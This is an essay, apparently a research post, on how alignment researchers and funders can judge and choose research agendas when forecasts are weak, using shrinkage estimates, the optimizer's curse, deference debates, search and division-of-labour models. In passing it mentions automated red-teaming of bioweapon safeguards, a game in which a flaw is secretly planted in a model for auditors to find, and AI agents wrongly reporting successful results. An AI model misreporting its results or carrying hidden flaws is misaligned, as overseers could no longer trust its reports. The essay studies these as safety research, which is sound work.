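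Anthropic's goal for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is one of the few alignment-related targets with both a date and a test. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" that by 1 January 2027 it could build an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that worked as well as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders who attack them for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October, 87 days early, after comparing an automated system with outside attacks on its biological-weapons safeguards.

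If moderate confidence meant 60%, the forecast's Brier score is 0.16. One result is weak evidence of forecasting skill, and Anthropic judged its own success. The goal was also much easier to forecast than a research agenda, since the company already had a technical path in mind, needed less than a year and had a rival to compare itself with.

### Surveys that rate agendas

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a survey in which 53 specialists rated 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability, the two judgements a funder needs. In a broader survey by the company AE Studio in 2024, few alignment researchers thought current work was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI.

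Neither survey can be scored against outcomes, because a high rating for tractability does not specify what researchers will achieve, by when or with how much money. Agreement among the specialists would be only weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, because experts can share a mistake, as the DeepMind and Anthropic teams may have done with SAEs.

A later panel could judge how far each of the 105 areas had advanced, without seeing the original ratings. Funders may follow the ratings and speed up progress in the favoured areas, so the panel would have to compare areas that received similar funding.

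### Why the record is so thin

Bets on alignment agendas are hard to judge, mainly because there is no agreed test of whether an agenda has succeeded. Amodei's target, for example, is a tool that detects "most" of a model's problems, but checking this requires knowing how many problems there are, including those nobody has found. Anthropic has tried to address this problem with a game in which one team secretly gives a model a flaw and other teams look for it. Several teams found the flaw, some with the help of interpretability, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises on its own.

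"Reliably" is just as hard to define, since a tool can fail by missing problems or by raising false alarms. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, a tool that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would be right in only about 15% of its alarms. Whether that is reliable enough depends on how disruptive an alarm is and what happens when the tool misses something.

Tests can also stop working as models improve. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's standard tests, so anyone who had scored alignment agendas by those tests would have recorded complete success. Experts also measure progress on a single agenda in more than one way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by more than 20 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, discusses several axes of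 progress for mechanistic interpretability.

There are also very few cases. If six independent bets had produced one success, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. The real bets are not independent. Amodei and Leike both co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback, and Leike went on to lead OpenAI's four-year effort. Anthropic and DeepMind were betting on the same method.

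Agendas rarely keep the same goal long enough for anyone to check whether they met it. MIRI changed its main focus in 2017, 2020 and 2024. OpenAI's team lasted less than a quarter of its planned four years, and both of the largest interpretability teams replaced their original aim. Changing course is often the right decision, but it leaves the original forecasts untested. If each agenda has a 20% chance of changing its goal each year, only about a third will still have their original goal after five years. The agendas that change are probably those that were going badly, so judging the field only by the goals that reach their deadlines will make its forecasts look better than they were.

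## How much weight should alignment researchers give their own judgement about agendas?

Few alignment bets have clear results, so researchers choosing an agenda have to rely largely on their own judgement. They can allow for its unreliability with shrinkage, a statistical method that moves an estimate toward the average for similar cases. Less reliable estimates should move further.

When evidence is weak, people seldom move their predictions toward the average by instinct. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the example of Julie, a university student about to graduate who could read fluently at age four. When people guess her average grade, most choose one about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading does not strongly predict university grades, so the best guess is closer to the average student's grade. A researcher who expects brilliant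 results from an agenda because it seems brilliant is making the same mistake.

### How far to shrink a judgement

Suppose a researcher's judgement J of an agenda equals its true value V plus an error E that is unrelated to V. If V and E follow bell curves and m is the average value of agendas in the same class, the best estimate of V is

m + k(J − m), where k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

The fraction k is the share of the variance in judgements that comes from real differences between agendas. It also equals r², the square of the correlation between the judgement J and the truth V. The error is uncorrelated with V, so the covariance of J and V is var(V). Dividing this by the two standard deviations gives r = √(var(V)/var(J)), and squaring r gives k.

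With r = 0.3, k is 0.09. If the average agenda is worth 100 points and true values have a standard deviation of 30, the researcher's judgements have a standard deviation of 100, most of it error. If the researcher judges an agenda to be worth 200, the best estimate is 100 + 0.09 × 100 = 109.

Averaging several people's judgements helps, but how much depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If the errors of n equally reliable judges have a correlation of ρ with one another, the error variance of their average is var(E) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. This gives the following values of k:

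| r for each judge | One judge | Five judges, independent errors | Five judges, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

The value 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured r for alignment agendas. Results from other fields imply values of about 0.1 for NIH scores and the citations of funded grants, nearly 0.4 for Open Philanthropy's staff, and about 0.5 for trial leaders predicting whether their treatments would show a benefit. An agenda takes longer than a trial and has a vaguer aim, which suggests a value in the lower half of that range.

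The formula applies to a raw impression, so someone who has already lowered an estimate to allow for their own fallibility would be shrinking it twice. The result also depends heavily on the class average, which gets 91% of the weight when k is 0.09. If the average agenda were worth 50 points instead of 100, the estimate for the agenda judged at 200 would fall from 109 to about 64. Nobody knows the average for alignment, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an agenda belongs with other alignment agendas or with experimental machine learning in general. This uncertainty matters most to someone deciding whether to work on alignment at all, and much less to someone choosing between two agendas in the same class.

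### Choosing still works, but the choice will disappoint

If a researcher shrinks every estimate by the same fraction toward the same average, the ranking of agendas stays the same. Their judgement can therefore still help them choose between agendas, even when the shrinkage is heavy.

Choosing the agenda that looks best is also better than choosing at random. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best-looking of ten agendas gains an average of r × 1.54 standard deviations of true value. With r = 0.3, that is 0.46 standard deviations, or about 14 points in the example. A random choice is worth 100 on average, while this researcher's choice is worth 114 and a perfect judge's is worth 146. The researcher picks the best agenda about 20% of the time, twice as often as random choice would.

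Differences in how reliable the judgements are can change the ranking of agendas. Suppose the prior estimate for every agenda is 100, and k is the weight given to a researcher's own judgement. The researcher judges a familiar agenda at 150, with k = 0.25, and a speculative one at 250, with k = 0.01. The best estimates are then 112.5 and 101.5, so the familiar agenda is the better choice even though the researcher rated it much lower. This is a reason to be wary of agendas whose main attraction is a very large estimated benefit that nobody can check.

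Even when a researcher chooses a good agenda, it will usually turn out to be worth less than they expected. The researcher in the example judges the best-looking of ten agendas to be worth 254 on average, but its true value averages 114. An agenda usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because the researcher overrated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and it also helps to explain why trial leaders are optimistic about the treatments they test.

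The EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The effect is weaker when the options really differ, because the best one more often has the highest estimate. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally put that average at 0.22, but a consultant found a mistake in their simulation. The corrected figure, published in Smith and Winkler (2007), shows that the curse fades more slowly than they had first thought as the options differ more.

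A researcher who doesn't know about the curse may keep changing agendas. In the example, the agenda that looks second best is judged to be worth 200 on average, but its true value averages only 109. A researcher who learns that their first choice is really worth 114 will be tempted to switch to the second, which would usually be a mistake even if switching took no time or effort. Disappointment with an agenda is a reason to leave only if it is greater than the disappointment the researcher would expect from the alternatives.

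The usual remedy is to shrink all the estimates before comparing them. The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and that he did the same in a similar paper a year later. This method can estimate the class average and the spread of true values from the data, so the researcher doesn't need to know them beforehand.

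Alignment researchers who have no outcomes to check forecasts against might use agreement between judges as a sign of reliability. This can give a judgement too much weight, because judges who make the same errors also agree. If each judge's forecasts correlate at 0.3 with outcomes and the judges' errors correlate at 0.5 with one another, their forecasts will correlate at about 0.55. An analyst relying on agreement would then give a single judge's forecast a weight (k) of 0.55 when it should be 0.09.

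### Which judgements experience can train

Whether r is nearer 0.1 or 0.5 depends partly on whether researchers have been able to learn from their mistakes. Kahneman studied errors of intuition, and Klein studied the skill of experts such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but they agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with fast, clear feedback, to learn those cues.

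Nurses who care for newborn babies can meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe some who recognised life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it, and some of their cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein consider long-range political events practically unpredictable, so experience does little to improve forecasts of them.

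Confidence in a judgement is a poor guide to its accuracy. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate.

Kahneman and Klein did not discuss alignment, but their conditions suggest a rough order for the judgements that alignment researchers make, from the easiest to learn to the hardest:

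| Judgement | When an answer comes | How clear the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a change to a training run will raise the score | Hours or days | Clear |
| Whether a new tool will beat a simple one on a known task | Weeks or months | Clear, if the simple tool is a strong rival |
| Whether a result will hold for the next generation of models | Months to a few years | Fairly clear |
| Whether developers will use what an agenda produces | Years | Clear, but use doesn't prove that it makes AI safer |
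| Whether an agenda will help align AI far more capable than people | Perhaps only after it matters | Disputed |

Alignment researchers can develop good intuition about experiments, but hardly any have had a chance to practise judging whole agendas. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. Weather forecasters, for instance, are better at predicting rain than hail. Kahneman thinks fractionated expertise helps explain overconfidence, because professionals get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks and then feel equally sure about long-term ones. An alignment researcher with hundreds of successful experiments could easily become overconfident about an agenda in the same way.

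Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Confident leaders of a research agenda may likewise help fulfil their own forecasts by attracting money and people.

These conditions apply to intuition, but many judgements about agendas rest on explicit arguments. If a researcher proves that a method must fail in certain circumstances, colleagues can check the proof immediately, whatever the researcher's record, so it deserves more weight than a hunch. But most arguments for an agenda also rely on an assumption about how future AI will work, which may take as long to check as the agenda itself.

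Simple formulas often predict better than people when cues are weak, mainly because formulas are consistent. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies in which formulas did better in 63 and people in 8, with no difference in the rest. Alignment agendas have too few clear outcomes for anyone to fit such a formula.

Researchers can still make their judgements more consistent. In another study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A formula fitted to each clinician's own judgements was almost always more accurate than the clinician. This suggests that researchers should score every agenda on the same written questions instead of forming an overall impression of each one. The improvement would probably be smaller than in medicine, because the questions might be wrong.

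### Reasons for less trust and for more

Researchers have too few results to learn how good their own judgement is. A researcher who compared their early ratings of 20 agendas with the outcomes and found a correlation of 0.3 could conclude only that the true correlation was probably between about −0.2 and 0.7. They would need more than 40 agendas to clearly distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from zero.

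Alignment researchers also have a stake in the agenda they work on. Trial leaders were far too optimistic about their own deadlines, and alignment researchers have similar reasons for optimism, including their reputations and years of effort. Correcting for this bias can change how they rank agendas, unlike ordinary shrinkage. If researchers tend to overrate their own agenda by 50 points, someone who gives theirs 200 and a rival 170 should lower their own score to 150 and prefer the rival.

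Consulting many colleagues helps less than a researcher might expect, because colleagues are likely to share errors. Many alignment researchers trained together, read the same papers and depend on the same few funders and companies. With r = 0.3 and errors correlated at 0.5, averaging a hundred people's judgements gives a k of 0.16, about the same as averaging two people's judgements when their errors are independent. A researcher who has already heard from several close colleagues would usually learn more from one competent person with a different background than from another colleague.

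On the other hand, someone who works on a problem every day knows things that outsiders don't. Like the nurses, a researcher may notice that something is wrong with a method before being able to explain it. This knowledge is most useful for judgements with fast feedback, such as whether a team can get a method working, and much less useful for judging whether the method will matter.

Fit and motivation can also outweigh differences in judged value. In the example, the top agenda looks two and a half times as valuable as the average, but shrinkage reduces its estimated advantage to 14%. A researcher who would be 20% more productive on an average agenda should therefore choose that one. This result depends on agendas not differing too much. If their values vary by factors of ten or a hundred, it makes more sense to shrink the logarithm of the estimate. With k = 0.09, the best estimate for an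 agenda that looks 100 times as valuable as a typical one is then about 1.5 times as valuable. Skill and enthusiasm could outweigh even that difference.

Third, the group benefits when researchers keep using their own judgement. If everyone adopts the average view, new opinions stop adding information, and a mistake in that view may go unnoticed. A researcher can help avoid this without believing that their own opinion is probably right.

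### Independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) distinguishes independent impressions from all-things-considered beliefs. An independent impression can draw on other people's arguments and evidence, but gives no weight to the mere fact that they hold a view. An all-things-considered belief also takes account of what others think and how reliable they are. For example, a researcher might have the independent impression that an agenda has a 60% chance of success, but believe the chance is 25% after taking account of several colleagues' scepticism.

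If people report only opinions that already take others' views into account, the same evidence can be counted more than once. Suppose three equally reliable researchers have impressions of 90%, 30% and 30%, which average 50%. The first reports 90%. The second averages this with their own 30% and reports 60%. The third averages the two reports with their own 30% and also reports 60%. Averaging the three reports gives 70%, because the first researcher's impression gets two thirds of the weight. If all three had written down their impressions before the discussion, the order of speaking would not have mattered.

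Aird therefore recommends being willing to report an independent impression, labelling it as one, and basing decisions on the all-things-considered belief. A reader disagreed about decisions, arguing that if all researchers followed their own impressions, the field's choices would roughly reflect the whole range of opinion, whereas following a shared belief could lead too many people to the same agenda. People also understand their own reasons in more detail. Someone who defers to a colleague may misunderstand the colleague's view and do something the colleague would consider useless. People may also work harder on a plan that makes sense to them.

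Aird accepted the points about understanding and motivation but only partly accepted the first point. People have very different skills, so it can be best for Alice and Bob to each work on what the other thinks is important. People who share a belief also don't all have to work on one agenda if they keep track of their uncertainty and deliberately spread their efforts. Another participant added that spreading efforts this way requires knowing what everyone else is already working on.

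How much weight researchers should give their own judgement seems to depend on the decision. Their own judgement is a good reason to spend two weeks testing an idea that colleagues dismiss, because the test takes little time and its results may inform everyone. Before committing several years, they should also consider what others believe, how well the work suits them, and how crowded the agenda already is. The case for deferring is stronger if the work could harm other people. A researcher who thinks it is safe to publish a dangerous method, when most informed colleagues disagree, may be the one who has most underestimated the risk.

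It may be hard to keep the two opinions apart. One of Aird's readers doubted that anyone can do so for long, because colleagues' opinions influence which arguments a person finds convincing. The reader suggested a division of labour in which people whose main contribution is their opinions concentrate on direct evidence and partly ignore what others believe. Their beliefs would then be less useful for making decisions but more useful to everyone else.

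### The debate over deference

The best-known case against too much deference is *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* (2017), it extends the idea of an efficient market to other human activities. Amateurs should doubt that they have spotted an underpriced share, because thousands of professionals would already have bought it. Yudkowsky argues that many institutions lack this competitive pressure, so their mistakes can persist and an outsider can sometimes spot one.

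Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) sets out the three causes Yudkowsky identifies. The first is that the people who make a decision may gain nothing by improving it. The second is that they may be unable to tell who has the right information, and the third is that a system may have several faults that nobody can fix alone. Yudkowsky's example of the first is the Bank of Japan, whose policy he and many others criticised for years. He thinks its officials risked their reputations by changing course but not by continuing to fail. The bank eventually changed its policy, and Alexander reports that the economy quickly improved.

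Yudkowsky also describes a simplified research system in which academics want citations and funders want to do good. A project that would help many people but earn few citations may then go undone, though just one researcher who cares more about helping people could fill the gap. Alignment has many such researchers and some funders who share their aims, so these incentives are a weaker explanation for why an excellent agenda is neglected there than in ordinary academia.

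The second cause seems more relevant, because funders have no reliable way to tell which alignment agenda will work. But a researcher who thinks everyone has overlooked a good agenda has the same difficulty, and if nobody can identify the experts, that researcher can't easily establish that they are one.

Gregory Lewis, who worked on biological risks, defended nearly the opposite view in 2017. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* credits him with separating "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered", a distinction Aird also makes. Lewis thinks one's own opinion should count for no more in the second kind of belief than that of any other equally reliable person. The averaging formula gives the same result, since each of five equally reliable judges supplies a fifth of the average, including the one doing the calculation.

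Yudkowsky objects that people can learn whether they are more reliable than others. He thinks it is a mistake to reason only from a general fact, such as "many people wrongly believe that they are unusually rational", and ignore evidence about one's own methods and results. He argues that a superintelligent machine that reasoned this way would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, since most of those who have believed themselves superintelligent were patients.

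Both positions fit the shrinkage formula, with different inputs. Suppose a researcher has r = 0.5 and four colleagues each have r = 0.3, with independent errors. The researcher's opinion should then get about 3.4 times the weight of each colleague's, or 46% of the total. If the researcher is actually no more accurate than the colleagues, the right share is 20%. Lewis thinks people who claim such an advantage are usually wrong, while Yudkowsky thinks some of them can show they are right.

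Yudkowsky gives an example of learning to defer. He and his colleague Anna Salamon disagreed about how to teach people to abandon failing projects. She wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened, but he wanted to write a careful script first. The script took about two months and failed. Salamon had heard his reasons and still disagreed, so he concluded that he should hesitate to overrule her in similar cases. Outsiders at the time would have thought he had the better record at teaching such skills. He deferred because he had tested her judgement against his own, not because of majority opinion or status.

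Critics of the book mostly accept that institutions can fail in the ways it describes, but they doubt that individuals can tell when they have found a real opportunity. The blogger Peter McCluskey wrote in *Book review* (2017) that people who claim to detect such failures should have decent evidence that they are better judges than average. Lewis thinks that even successful contrarians do better than chance but are still wrong more often than not, and that they should investigate their unusual ideas while continuing to believe that the consensus is probably right.

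A reader of the book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, made what may be the most useful criticism for choosing agendas. Yudkowsky explains why a good idea might remain untried, but a researcher needs to know how likely an untried idea is to be good. If a badly run field has 1,000 ideas that look good, of which 20 are, and it leaves half of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones untried, then only 10 of its 794 untried ideas are good, or about 1.3%. If a well-run field has 200 good ideas among its 1,000 and leaves only 5% of them untried, along with 80% of the bad ones, the figure is about 1.5%. Evidence that a field works badly therefore doesn't justify betting on a neglected agenda without an estimate of how many plausible agendas succeed, and nobody has that estimate for alignment.

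In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson liked the book but disputed part of its advice on testing ideas. Yudkowsky wants supporters of a theory to say in advance what it predicts, so that nobody can change the prediction later. Aaronson agrees that supporters should be able to do this, but thinks that outsiders must also be able to work out the predictions, because otherwise supporters can always say that a bad result doesn't count. In alignment, this means that an agenda's leaders should not be the only people who decide what would count as failure. Aaronson also defends a period of exploration before anyone has a hypothesis to test. A new agenda may need such a period, but researchers will have little evidence for either confidence or doubt until it ends.

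Daoust notes in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* that many philosophers think rational people must regard their own standards of reasoning as among the best available, since otherwise they would have no reason to use them. Daoust argues that people with limited abilities can reasonably doubt their own standards when they cooperate, as jurors do. Like jurors, alignment researchers have to combine imperfect opinions, but a research field doesn't need to reach a single verdict.

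Yudkowsky advises people to "bet on everything" where they can find out the answer. This could help settle the argument with Lewis in individual cases, provided that researchers record their impressions before hearing other people's. *Impression track records* discusses a similar suggestion by Katja Grace. A record of all-things-considered beliefs reflects both a researcher's own judgement and their skill at choosing whom to follow, so a high score doesn't show that their impressions deserve extra weight. But most bets that resolve soon will be about experiments and tools, so winning them is little evidence of skill at choosing an agenda.

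## How should effort be divided among agendas when forecasts are weak?

Even when researchers can hardly tell which agenda will succeed, they have to decide which to try first, and funders have to decide how many to support at once. Economists and philosophers have studied both decisions, and some of their answers don't require accurate forecasts.

### Trying a long shot first

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a searcher, Pandora, with several closed boxes. She pays a fee to open each box and see the reward inside. She can open as many as she likes, one after another, but can keep only the best reward. Weitzman had research in mind, since a company may develop several ways of making the same product but will use only one.

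For each box, Pandora works out a value z, at which the cost c of opening the box equals the expected gain above z:

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here x is the reward and E means the average over everything the box might contain. If someone offered Pandora a guaranteed reward of z, she would not care whether she took it at once or opened the box first. She should open the box with the highest z, and stop when she has found a reward larger than the z of every box still closed. If a box worth opening holds a reward R with probability p and is otherwise empty, then

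z = R − c/p

Suppose two agendas each cost 1 to try. One pays 10 with a 50% chance, so its z is 10 − 1/0.5 = 8. The other pays 40 with a 5% chance, so its z is 40 − 1/0.05 = 20. The riskier agenda should come first because its z is higher, even though its average profit is 1 and the safer agenda's is 4.

Starting with the long shot is better because someone who starts with the safer agenda will go on to the long shot anyway. Even after the safer agenda yields 10, a 5% chance of gaining another 30 is worth 1.5 and costs only 1. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the same explanation for a similar example. Starting with the long shot saves the cost of the safer agenda in the 5% of cases where the long shot succeeds.

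That saving is tiny, since the average profit is 4.80 with the long shot first and 4.75 with it second. In Weitzman's own example, the better order is worth 56.3 and the worse one 55.9. Whether anyone tries the long shot at all matters more than the order, because the safer agenda alone yields only 4.

This is encouraging for people with weak forecasts, because trying the long shot first raises the average profit by 0.80 if its chance is 5%, but lowers it by only 0.28, from 4 to 3.72, if its chance is really 2%. However, the long shot comes first only because its reward is larger. If every agenda would solve the same problem equally well, researchers should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost.

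### Where the rule breaks down

Weitzman warned that his rule doesn't generalise easily. If a deadline leaves time to try only one agenda, the safer one is the better choice, because its average profit is four times that of the riskier one.

The value of one agenda may also depend on whether another succeeds. Suppose two agendas each take 1 unit of effort and have a 50% chance of success, and that success in both is worth 20 units but success in only one is worth nothing. Someone who valued them one at a time would try neither. Trying one, and then the other only if the first succeeds, gives an average net gain of 3.5 units.

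The rule also assumes that opening a box reveals what is in it. Alignment researchers often can't tell whether an agenda has succeeded. For example, sparse autoencoders have given plausible explanations of networks that had learned nothing. If 5% of agendas succeed and a test wrongly passes 10% of the failures, only about a third of the apparent successes are real, so anyone who stops searching at the first one will usually stop too early.

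*Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) analyzes a variant in which the searcher may take a box without opening it, which can change both the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop. Similarly, AI companies can adopt a safety method without finding out whether it works.

Finally, Weitzman assumed that opening one box gives no information about the others. When it does, he thought it plausible to start with a box whose reward is closely correlated with the rest. In interpretability, for example, this would favour testing the idea of superposition before building several tools that depend on it.

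### Why a field should spread its bets

Pandora searches alone, but a field can try several agendas at once. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) tells a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. All agree that the X-ray method is more promising, so each sensibly uses it. They never find the structure, because only model-building could have revealed it.

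Kitcher's point is that extra people help less and less. In one version of his argument, n people using a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly additional people help. If N people are available and only one of the two methods can work, the best number to put on the more promising one is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/(2k)

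Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and the methods have chances of 50% and 20%. The best split is 59 to 41. The table shows the chance that somebody finds the structure, first if the chemists' forecasts are right and then if they have the two methods the wrong way round:

| Chemists on each method | Forecasts right | Forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 59 and 41 | 65% | 63% |
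| 50 and 50 | 64% | 64% |

In a large field, an even split between two good agendas requires no forecast and does almost as well as the best split, so the field loses little if it can't rank them. The forecast matters much more in a small field, because with 18 chemists or fewer, all of them should use the more promising method.

Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. A field that divides its researchers among too many such methods may get nothing from any of them, and no researcher gains by being the first to leave a crowded method for an empty one. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors can solve this by moving a whole group at once. A funder could do the same.

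Self-interest can help too. If the chemists all want a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, some will leave the crowded method for a better chance at the prize. In the example they end up divided 79 to 21, with a 62% chance of success, which is higher than if they had all chosen the more promising method. Vanity and stubbornness may therefore help a field, even when they make individuals worse judges.

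The main weakness of Kitcher's model is its assumption that scientists know the odds and can recognise a correct answer. Kitcher replied that knowing the odds idealises scientists' rough sense that too many people are using a method. But his prize works only if a judge can tell who has succeeded, which is hard in alignment. University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes an alternative from the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who criticised Kitcher's model with Ryan Muldoon. Weisberg's alternative treats research approaches as points on a landscape, and scientists learn how high each point is only by exploring.

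### Agreeing too early

In 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled how scientists learn which of two methods is better. One method succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. In each round, every scientist runs 1,000 trials of the method they currently think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts.

Zollman found that groups in which each scientist heard from only two others were more likely to settle on the better method than groups in which everyone saw everyone's results. In a well-connected group, a run of unlucky results from the better method can persuade everyone to drop it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Stubbornness can also prevent this, but if scientists are both stubborn and isolated, the group may take far too long to agree.

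*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) later weakened the case for isolation by rerunning the model with other settings. For six scientists, the advantage of having few contacts shrank to about 2 percentage points when the two methods succeeded 51% and 50% of the time, and it disappeared when the better method reached 53%. With 100 scientists and success rates of 50.1% and 50%, well-connected groups chose correctly 99% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds, while groups with few contacts always chose correctly but took 1,977 rounds.

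Zollman's historical example is also doubtful. Most stomach ulcers come from a bacterium, but researchers abandoned the bacterial theory for decades. The usual explanation is a 1954 study in which Eddy Palmer, a prominent doctor, examined more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed papers from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already largely abandoned the theory. They suspect that other cases in which scientists shared too much information will be hard to find.

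Rosenstock and colleagues still found, in all the models they examined, that a period of disagreement helps a field avoid dropping good ideas. They recommend having some scientists test the method that looks worse, rather than having scientists hide results from one another. Alignment resembles the difficult cases in which early agreement does the most harm, because it has few researchers and little data on which agenda is better. Two of its largest interpretability teams bet on sparse autoencoders at about the same time. Paying a few people to pursue an unpopular agenda would be a cheap precaution.

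### How alignment funders choose

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, leads the Alignment Project, a fund supported by governments, companies and philanthropists. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications. The fund shortlisted 101 and supported 60, on topics ranging from economics to the mathematics of training. It had £27 million available in total, or about £450,000 per supported project.

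The fund divides its support among several research areas. In its introduction to them, UK AISI said it had deliberately concentrated on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. This is close to what Kitcher would recommend, although it relies on UK AISI's judgement of what others have underrated.

The first round of selection was the strictest. Applicants had up to 500 words to describe the problem and their approach, and another 500 for what they would deliver and when. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the first decisions came one week after the deadline and eliminated about seven applications in eight. Staff who reviewed these short proposals then helped the shortlisted applicants improve them. A separate panel assessed the full versions, so nobody judged a proposal they had helped to write.

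According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a proposal had to pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. Weitzman's rule would let a very large reward make up for a low chance of success, but requiring proposals to pass every criterion may exclude such projects. UK AISI also didn't ask applicants for a probability of success on the first-stage form, so nobody can use the form to check their calibration.

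The fund pays researchers monthly, after they report on milestones, much as DARPA does. If a team can't finish, the funders review the project and may stop paying or ask for some of the money back, unless the team has a good reason. These rules protect the funders from teams that don't deliver, but are less suited to a team that does the promised work and learns that its idea is wrong. Unless the funders count that as a good reason to stop, the team has an incentive to keep going.

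Most projects were to last 6 to 24 months, so a longer agenda would need further grants. UK AISI had planned to open another round in summer 2026 but now says a similar programme is unlikely that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*).

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funds many agendas at once. Its 2025 call for technical safety research offered about $40 million across 21 areas, and more if the proposals were good enough, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving — Description*. The areas included model transparency and attacks that make models misbehave. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, says applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest.

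Coefficient Giving relies more on its own staff to find neglected work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a training placement with the team, says that staff assess possible projects for importance, neglectedness and tractability, interview outside experts, and encourage people to start work that nobody is doing. Before issuing a call for proposals, staff usually read the literature and collect many outside opinions. Consulting more experts adds little if they all share the same mistakes. Funding 21 areas protects against such mistakes better than asking a hundred people to choose the best one.

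### When AI agents can do the trying

AI agents could reduce the need for forecasts by making attempts take less effort. In the earlier example, the long shot takes 1 unit of effort and returns 40 if it succeeds, so it is worth trying if its chance of success is above 2.5%. If agents cut the effort to 0.01, a chance above one in 4,000 is enough. Researchers could then try almost everything and would have little reason to predict what will work.

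But somebody still has to check the results. If checking was free before and now takes human work worth 0.5, the total cost falls only from 1 to 0.51, and the long shot needs a 1.3% chance of success. Unreliable reports make this worse. Suppose agents try 1,000 ideas, of which 10 work, and wrongly report success for 5% of the rest. About 60 ideas will appear to work, but only one in six of those will actually work.

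In TasteVal, the best model outpaced human experts, but every problem came with a clear score. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, agents currently make attempting a problem take less effort than forecasting whether it is tractable. On alignment agendas, agents can run many of the experiments, but people must still decide whether the results mean anything. Better tests of success would help more than making attempts easier, because without those tests, more attempts mostly produce more reports for people to read.

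### Slow agendas and short timelines

An alignment agenda may be worthless if it finishes after the AI it was meant to make safe. Suppose that powerful AI is equally likely to arrive in each future year if it has not arrived already, and that m is the number of years by which it has an even chance of arriving. An agenda that takes T years then finishes in time with probability 2^(−T/m):

| Even chance of powerful AI within | One-year agenda | Five-year agenda | Ten-year agenda |
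|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 71% | 18% | 3% |
| 5 years | 87% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 years | 97% | 84% | 71% |
| 2 or 20 years, equally likely | 84% | 51% | 37% |

Someone sure of the two-year figure should choose a ten-year agenda over a one-year agenda only if it would be about 23 times as valuable. For someone who thinks two years and 20 years are equally likely, it needs to be only 2.3 times as valuable. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts by more than a year during three months in 2026, so it would be unwise to plan as if any one date were certain.

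Slow agendas could be more attractive than they appear in the table, because their early results may be useful even if the agenda is never completed, and AI may speed up the later stages. Neither possibility helps much if the slow part is waiting to see how future models behave.

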